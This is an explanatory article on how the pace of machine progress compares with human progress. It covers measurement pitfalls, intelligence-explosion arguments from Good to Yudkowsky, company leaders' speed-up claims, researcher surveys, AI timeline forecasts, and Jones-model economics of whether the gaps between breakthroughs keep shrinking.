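# How fast machines and humans advance technology, and what happens when breakthroughs come closer together

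## What is compared and how a rate of progress is measured

The pace of technological progress is the rate at which new tools, methods and knowledge change what people can do. For most of history, people alone set that pace. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now affect it too, because they improve from year to year and some have begun to produce discoveries. This has led researchers and company leaders to ask whether breakthroughs, which in many fields come years apart, could one day come days or hours apart. A breakthrough here means an advance large enough to change what can happen in a field. There is no agreed threshold for "large enough", so every count of breakthroughs depends on where the person counting sets it.

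### Two comparisons

The claim that machines progress faster than humans can mean that machines improve faster than people do, or that they make discoveries faster than people do. A robot hand could double its dexterity every year without discovering anything, and a program could prove theorems faster than mathematicians without changing after its release. The two kinds of progress overlap in AI research, where a machine's discovery may be a better way to build AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models this loop, in which each system helps to build a more capable successor.

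How quickly a machine finishes a task is another separate matter. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a company can roughly halve an AI model's response time by using more computing power to serve it, but few people would then call the model smarter.

Treating machines and humans as entirely separate is also a little misleading. Brundage (2015) observed in *Modeling Progress in AI* that people design the algorithms, so they are causally responsible for the machines' progress. To that extent, the first comparison is between how fast engineers improve machines and how fast people improve themselves. Brundage concluded that the less human fine-tuning a system needs to reach a given performance, the more progress that performance represents.

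Human progress also needs to be defined. It can mean one person's learning, which may be very fast at first and then level off. It can mean the best performance any human has reached, which in a mature sport improves by fractions of a per cent. Or it can mean the output of research institutions, which can grow through hiring even if no individual gets any better.

The measured gap between machine and human progress depends heavily on which humans are used for comparison, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a machine's score rises by 100 per cent a year. The ratio of its growth rate to the human rate is 1 for a beginner who also doubles her score in her first year, 25 for a research system whose output grows 4 per cent a year, and 1,000 for a world record that improves by 0.1 per cent a year. For discoveries, an institution is usually the fair comparison, since most human discoveries come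 from institutions. A single scientist is a very low bar for a thousand AI agents running at once. The result of that comparison also depends on whether one counts calendar time from start to finish or the total hours worked by all the people or agents.

### Rates, doublings and gaps

The level of a quantity is its value at one moment, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a stated time. The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity doubles in about 35 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year, and in one year if it grows by 100 per cent a year.

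Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. Something that doubles every year has a constant growth rate, so it isn't accelerating, though people often say it is because it adds more each year than the year before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of task these systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. That growth is fast, but it would be accelerating only if the doubling time were falling. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, for example, growth would rise to about 11-fold a year.

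A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does, and the acceleration can be hard to see on a chart. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line looked fairly straight, but revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. Most of this acceleration came from a change in the companies' shares of the total. OpenAI was growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share increased.

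A gap is the calendar time between one breakthrough, or one doubling of a measure, and the next. Those two kinds of gap can behave quite differently. Ord separates the doubling time from what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop from one AI system to its successor. The formula is:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(new capability ÷ old capability)

Suppose each generation takes exactly a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then six weeks. New systems still arrive once a year, so saying that "the gap has shrunk to six weeks" could wrongly suggest a new invention every six weeks.

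The time between breakthroughs is also a flawed measure of the rate of progress, because whoever announces the advances can choose how large each one is. Lewis imagines a company that holds a much better model for about six months. It can release the model all at once or as a hundred small upgrades that add up to the same improvement. In the second case, new "best models" arrive less than two days apart, though the technology has improved by the same amount.

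### Speed-up factors

A speed-up factor is how many times faster progress runs than it would without AI, or than it ran in a stated earlier period. A speed-up over an earlier period is easier to observe, because the other comparison requires an estimate of how fast the same people would have progressed without AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) described a threefold speed-up over an earlier period, in which the progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months.

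Even then, the factor depends on what is being sped up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note whose assumptions some colleagues at METR dispute, worked out what this would imply for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But AI research also needs computing power, so research and development as a whole speeds up less. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, a figure Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it speeds up by 2.8 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8 times. If the model is right, 8, 2.8 and 1.8 are all correct factors for the same company in the same quarter.

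The 8 is also less reliable than it looks, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and people with AI make things they would never have bothered to make by hand. Kwa's examples of such things from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. For this reason, METR (2026) asked respondents separately about the speed and the value of their work in a survey of AI use at work.

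The two versions can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR review found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that METR gave the staff figure very little weight, partly because a gain for one worker does not produce an equal gain for the company.

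### A worked example

Level and rate are easy to confuse when one side starts far behind. For example, a machine that scores 10 points and doubles its score every year has a lower level but a higher percentage growth rate than a person who scores 1,000 points and gains 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Machine | Person | Machine's gain that year | Person's gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | | |
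| 1 | 20 | 1,020 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,040 | 20 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 80 | 1,061 | 40 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 160 | 1,082 | 80 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 320 | 1,104 | 160 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 640 | 1,126 | 320 | 22.1 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,149 | 640 | 22.5 |

In percentage terms the machine grows 50 times faster. In points it gains half as much as the person in the first year, and the person's lead actually widens for two years, from 990 points to just over 1,000. The machine overtakes when 10 × 2ᵗ = 1,000 × 1.02ᵗ, which gives

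t = ln 100 ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.02) ≈ 6.8 years.

A year before the crossing, the machine still has only about half the person's score. If the person began 10,000 times ahead instead of 100 times, the wait would only double, to 13.7 years. These figures assume that the machine keeps doubling. If it levels off at 900 points, it never overtakes the person, despite its rapid growth in the first six years.

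*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) placed AI in the early rows of such a table on one measure, the length of the software tasks a system can complete. It described AI on that measure as "behind and closing, not ahead and pulling away".

### The problem of scale

The example assumed that points are a meaningful unit. Measured on other scales, the same facts give different rates of progress. In the first year, the machine gains half as much as the person in points, but 35 times as much on a logarithmic scale. On a scale of ranks, nothing changes for 6.8 years, and then the two swap places.

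The date of the crossing, however, does not depend on the units. It stays at 6.8 years under any rescaling that keeps scores in order, as long as both sides are rescaled the same way. Claims about who is ahead, and since when, are therefore more robust than claims about who is moving faster.

This matters if, as Lewis argues, capability has no natural unit of the kind distance has. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets 4. The scores show that the higher scorer is probably better, which is an ordinal claim (one about order). Measuring how much better requires an interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Saying "twice as good" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius has equal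 intervals but no true zero, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree.

The value of a point also varies from task to task. Lewis suggests that the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may matter most for an autopilot. Any success rate above zero might be transformative for a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, and further improvement would be a bonus.

Chess looks like the best case for a real unit of progress, since being good at chess is close to being likely to win. Even chess has two natural scales, though, and whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on which one is used. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord notes that the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, which makes the same improvement exponential in the odds of winning.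 A program that gained a steady 100 Elo points a year would double its odds against a fixed opponent about every 14 months.

AI progress is also hard to measure because systems learn to ace each test. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that someone then writes a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. One solution is a capability index, which merges many tests into one scale. The scale's units are a convention, so a percentage growth rate for such an index is meaningless. For example, Lewis reports that the index run by the research group Epoch AI once gave the model GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because Epoch changed how it set the scale.

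The other approach is to measure AI capability in human time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Minutes have a true zero and can be doubled, so the time horizon appears to put capability on a ratio scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a seven-month doubling into growth of over 200 per cent a year and concludes that AI systems become over three times more capable each year.

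The arithmetic is right for minutes, but the step from minutes to capability is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the upgrade is 1.3, compared with about 14 between one-second tasks and Opus 4.5, which seems much more sensible. Lewis argues that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a steady improvement in ability appears as exponential growth in minutes. He allows that time could instead be the true measure of ability and test scores the distorted one, but then a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate would also have become better at maths by many orders of magnitude.

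How long a task takes also depends on who does it, so a "two-hour task" for one person may take another much more or less time. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its recruited testers at tasks from METR's own code.

Whether progress has sped up can also depend on the choice of scale, so a claim that it has is incomplete without the measure used. In the table above, the machine gains 10 points in the first year and 320 in the sixth, which is 32 times faster in points but no faster in doublings.

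### The kinds of evidence

Economic models identify when the gaps between breakthroughs would keep shrinking, but their accuracy depends on the values people put into them. Historical series, including estimates of human research productivity, cover decades or centuries but depend on somebody's list of what counts as an advance. Contests between robots and people at the same task give the clearest comparison of performance levels, though usually on narrow tasks. Trends in AI test scores supply most of the published growth rates and are the most affected by the problem of scale. Experiments that compare work with and without AI come closest to measuring a true speed-up factor, but they cover small groups and short periods. Company data cover the places where AI does the most research, but the companies decide what outsiders may publish. Case reports of results that AI reached in hours or days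 prove that a short gap is possible but don't show how often one occurs.

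## Claims that breakthroughs could come days or hours apart

The idea that machines could make advances within days or hours of each other is much older than any data that could test it. It grew out of a short argument about machine design from the 1960s, and later writers added speeds and dates. Leaders of AI companies now mostly claim something more modest, a century of progress in a decade. At that rate, breakthroughs that now come a year apart would come about five weeks apart.

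### Machines that design better machines

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He favoured this, and opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

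This argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but it would hold just as well if each took ten years to build. It also doesn't establish how large the improvements would be. If successive machines gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, they would keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the technology think tank IEET, also notes that Good was more concerned with how the explosion begins than with the speed of its later stages.

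Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, according to SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry on a site that tracks such predictions. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that it would happen within thirty years. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world once it happened.

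### The four-year series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supplied the missing interval in a 1996 essay. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), begins with the question of what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research. Its opening lines, quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), describe speed as doubling every two years, then every two years of work, and then every two subjective years, meaning years as the researcher experiences them.

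An AI whose hardware has doubled in speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. So the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that six months. The whole infinite series has a finite sum:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Speed afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
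| 4th | 3 months | 16 times |
| 8th | 5.7 days | 256 times |
| 11th | 17 hours | 2,048 times |
| 16th | 32 minutes | 65,536 times |

Progress would feel fairly slow for nearly all of the four years. After three years, people would have seen only two doublings. Doublings would come less than a week apart only in the last eleven days, and less than a day apart only in the last day and a half. The series also isn't tied to a calendar date, because it starts only when AIs match human researchers.

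The four-year figure is very sensitive to delay. Suppose each doubling includes one month that faster thinking can't shorten, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The gaps then shrink towards one month but never below it, so the series no longer has a finite sum. Computing speed would still end up growing about 4,000-fold a year, but no two doublings would ever come days apart. The four-year figure therefore requires every step of the work to speed up along with the thinking. It also requires hardware that can keep doubling without reaching a physical limit.

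Yudkowsky later considered a weaker version of the loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined engineers at the chipmaker Intel working with computers ten years older or newer than their own. He guessed that the time they needed to double the number of transistors on a chip would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, because computing power wasn't what limited their research. This doesn't quite retract the 1996 series, because the Intel engineers still think at human speed, whereas the engineers in that series run on the chips themselves.

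### Evolution, accelerating returns and emulated minds

In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American*, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to match lizards around 2010, mice around 2020, monkeys around 2030 and humans around 2040. By his reckoning, this would repeat the evolution of human intelligence about ten million times faster, in 30 years instead of roughly 300 million. Natural selection is very slow, and human engineers would make the improvements in Moravec's forecast, so the comparison mostly shows that engineering is faster than evolution.

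In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues, partly from a chart of past milestones, that the rate of progress in technology in general doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years. By 2100 the rate would be 1,024 times what it was in 2000, and a year's worth of progress at the 2000 rate would take under nine hours.

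*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. In the book, a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it does nearly three years of human thinking in a day. Hanson expected the economy to double about once a month, an estimate he based on earlier jumps in growth. If a doubling now takes 15 years, the economy would grow about 180 times faster, a much smaller speedup than the thousandfold one in thinking, even though emulations could also be copied in huge numbers.

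### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Techno-Science reports that his *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) extended this prospect to scientific and economic progress more broadly, provided that sufficiently capable AI arrives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered a larger speedup in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that if AI allows a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will be very different. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than anyone else in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang expected dramatically faster research but doesn't include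 a figure for how much faster.

Converted into speed-up factors, these claims are far apart.

| Claim | Speed-up factor | A one-year gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, slowest reading: 50 years in ten | 5 | 73 days |
| A century in a decade | 10 | 37 days |
| Amodei, fastest reading: 100 years in five | 20 | 18 days |
| Altman: a decade in a month | 120 | 3 days |
| Kurzweil's rate for 2100 | 1,024 | 9 hours |

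Breakthroughs that now come a year apart would come within days or hours of each other only in the last two rows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI will probably deliver a century's progress in under a decade, illustrates the tenfold case by compressing the years after 1925. People would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb around 200 days later. That pace would be frightening for a government, but it is still much slower than breakthroughs arriving days apart.

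The gap between breakthroughs also depends heavily on how many fields are counted. If a hundred fields each produce one breakthrough a year, a breakthrough already arrives somewhere every three or four days, without any acceleration. A claim that breakthroughs will come days apart is therefore only impressive if it concerns a single field, or advances so large that they are rare in all fields combined.

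### Does faster thinking mean faster invention?

These claims assume that invention speeds up roughly as much as thinking does. EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia, gives the extreme case of a mind that processes information a million times faster than a human and would live through a subjective year in about 30 seconds. But if a discovery takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, speeding up the thinking a million times would still leave six months. The assumption is most plausible in mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects larger speed-ups there than in particle physics or drug development.

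In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann attacked the reasoning. He began by denying that technology had accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. This is weak evidence, because it depends on which inventions one thinks matter. One reader replied with a long list of innovations since 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping.

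Nordmann's argument against extrapolation was stronger. Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Other fields have no such plan. People using brain–computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extended the trend to predict communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate intensely to send each bit, a limit not reflected in the trend.

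Good and Yudkowsky could still be right even if past technology did not accelerate, because they argued from a feedback loop that had not yet started. Nordmann's example of the "lab on a chip" is more of a problem for them. These devices greatly increased the number of measurements a laboratory could take from one drop of blood. But doctors already had more data than they could use, and better diagnosis depended on advances in pathology and physiology that the chips did not provide. The same bottleneck could hold back an AI that produced hypotheses a thousand times faster than anyone could test them.

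Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, raised a different objection to Good on its blog. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for over 30 years, yet the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Exponential improvements in computing power and algorithms may therefore produce only steady gains in intelligence. But the programs' odds of winning rose exponentially, so we can't settle the question from the chess record without knowing which of the two scales corresponds to the ability to invent things.

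### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about this feedback loop since 2016. It presents them with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median answer was 41 to 60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

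Respondents were more cautious about timing in a related question about the period after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80 per cent chance that it would be so after thirty years. These medians did not change between 2016 and 2023 either.

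Meanwhile, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved almost two decades earlier. The combined forecast gave it even odds of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, moved the date to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But at least until 2023, researchers didn't think the process that begins with such machines would run any faster than they had previously expected.

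The researchers' view of what drives AI progress also casts some doubt on the premise that thinking speed is decisive. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine the past decade with half as much of various inputs. The researchers estimated that slower declines in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least harmful changes. If that is right, adding many artificial researchers would help less than Good's argument suggests, unless those researchers also made computing cheaper. However, opinions varied widely, and unusually many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

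No single date from these surveys is very reliable. In 2023, respondents who gave the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and 10 per cent in 2024.

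Economic forecasts have been much more modest. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and the public about three scenarios for AI up to 2030. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, only the AI experts expected the economy to grow by more than 4 per cent a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* Breakthroughs could still be frequent, since a proof or a new algorithm may add little to output for years, but these forecasts are hard to reconcile with technology in general advancing ten times faster by 2030.

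### Forecasts of AI research by AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its dates. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75.

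Forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

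The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, the top of which matches the threefold speed-up it had asked forecasters about in 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these estimates to calculate an AI speed-up factor of 1.7 (about 2 to the power 0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a factor that high by November.

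They then tried several ways of projecting the trend:

- A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
- The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027.
- Staff reports of how much more productive AI made them pointed to mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave February 2027. Requiring a factor of 1.2 in May as well pushed the date later.

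The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on data from the same company, and the authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. But Croxton reported that month in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

These are forecasts of when machines will take over AI research. The present speed-up, a factor of 1.7, fits a year's progress into seven months. It would have to be about 215 times larger for advances that once came a year apart to arrive daily.

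### The record of the forecasts

Most of the long-range predictions were too early. The twentieth century ended without Good's machine, and Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. Some prominent short-range predictions also failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public forecasts and marked four as misses. They included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a tiny sample, and the site favours bold forecasts. Some of the misses were fairly close. According to Telling the Future, Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of the company's own new code in May 2026.

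Panels of forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

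| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

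Todd blamed his own wrong forecasts partly on hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. A model whose score has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent may later double its score from 10 to 20, rather than rise by two points to 12. Forecasters did much better on the economy, as most had correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

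Most of these measures track how fast machines improve, but those in mathematics track how fast they make discoveries. Forecasts of those discoveries were badly wrong. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Common Dreams reports that about two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having a new idea.

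## Economic models of whether the gaps keep shrinking

Good's argument leaves open whether each improvement would come sooner than the one before. An equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 can answer this if its parameters are known. Jones used it to model how research produces economic growth, and several groups have since applied it to AI.

### The Jones model

In the model, L is research effort, which at its simplest is the number of researchers. A is the stock of ideas. For AI, A usually stands for how efficiently software uses computing power. New ideas arrive at the rate

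dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because people working side by side often duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, L^λ ÷ A^β. So if β is 1 and the number of researchers never changes, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

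Technology (A) grows at a steady rate only if research effort (L) keeps growing, and A then grows λ ÷ β times as fast as L. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, values from work on research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year when research effort grows by 4 per cent a year.

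### When AI supplies the effort

Better software could increase the number of AI researchers, though not human ones. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest case L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the gaps between doublings shrink if λ is larger than β and grow if it is smaller.

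Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes 21 months. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before.

| λ, with β = 1 | Each gap, compared with the last | Doublings before the gap is one day | Improvement by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | Never | | |
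| 1.0 | The same | Never | | |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | About 38 | 200 billion-fold | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | About 15 | 33,000-fold | 20 months |
| 2.0 | Half | About 8 | 180-fold | 12 months |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's series with a shorter first gap.

Software may not have room for as much improvement as the improvement column requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. The paper suggests that software could go well beyond the brain's efficiency. But if software could improve only 100,000-fold, then at λ = 1.2 the gap would shrink only tenfold, from six months to 18 days, before progress ran out. At λ = 1.5 it would barely reach one day. Progress could therefore accelerate for years without doublings ever coming a day apart.

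A λ above 1 makes sense here despite duplicated work, because a company can spend a gain in efficiency on smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. If smarter researchers add more than extra ones, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, then doubling A more than doubles the effective research effort, which has the same effect on the gaps as a higher λ.

### Estimating the returns to software research

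A feedback loop can be weak. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, so those at Xerox could design the next copier slightly faster. This was a loop in which machines helped build better machines, but it died out almost immediately.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI would be different. It assumes that AI does all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed, so only software can improve. It then compares how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. By the steady-growth result above, if efficiency has grown faster, λ ÷ β is above 1 and the gaps would shrink once AI supplied the effort.

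The rate at which efficiency has grown varies a lot between kinds of AI:

- The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019.
- For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though these were rougher estimates over shorter periods.
- For language models it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months.
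- The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

Forethought estimated that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles every six months. It judged that this is probably faster than the growth in the number of researchers, so progress would accelerate. The first systems able to do all AI research might then produce much better ones within months, using the same chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious and gives roughly even odds that progress would accelerate in this way.

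Progress in algorithms outside AI is less encouraging. In one analysis, nearly half of the algorithm families had almost no gains on large problems over several decades. Language models may belong with the families that improved faster, but whatever replaces them might not.

The number of researchers is also a poor measure of research effort. While AI companies were hiring, they also bought far more computing power for experiments. If those experiments produced some of the progress, crediting all of it to the researchers overstates how productive each one was, and a million artificial researchers would achieve less than expected.

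### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computing power as part of research effort. They also add a step to the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The question is whether this produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. In their model it does if

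return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The return to research is again λ ÷ β, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling a model's training computation has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which makes the last term 6.5 in the formula's units.

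They had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

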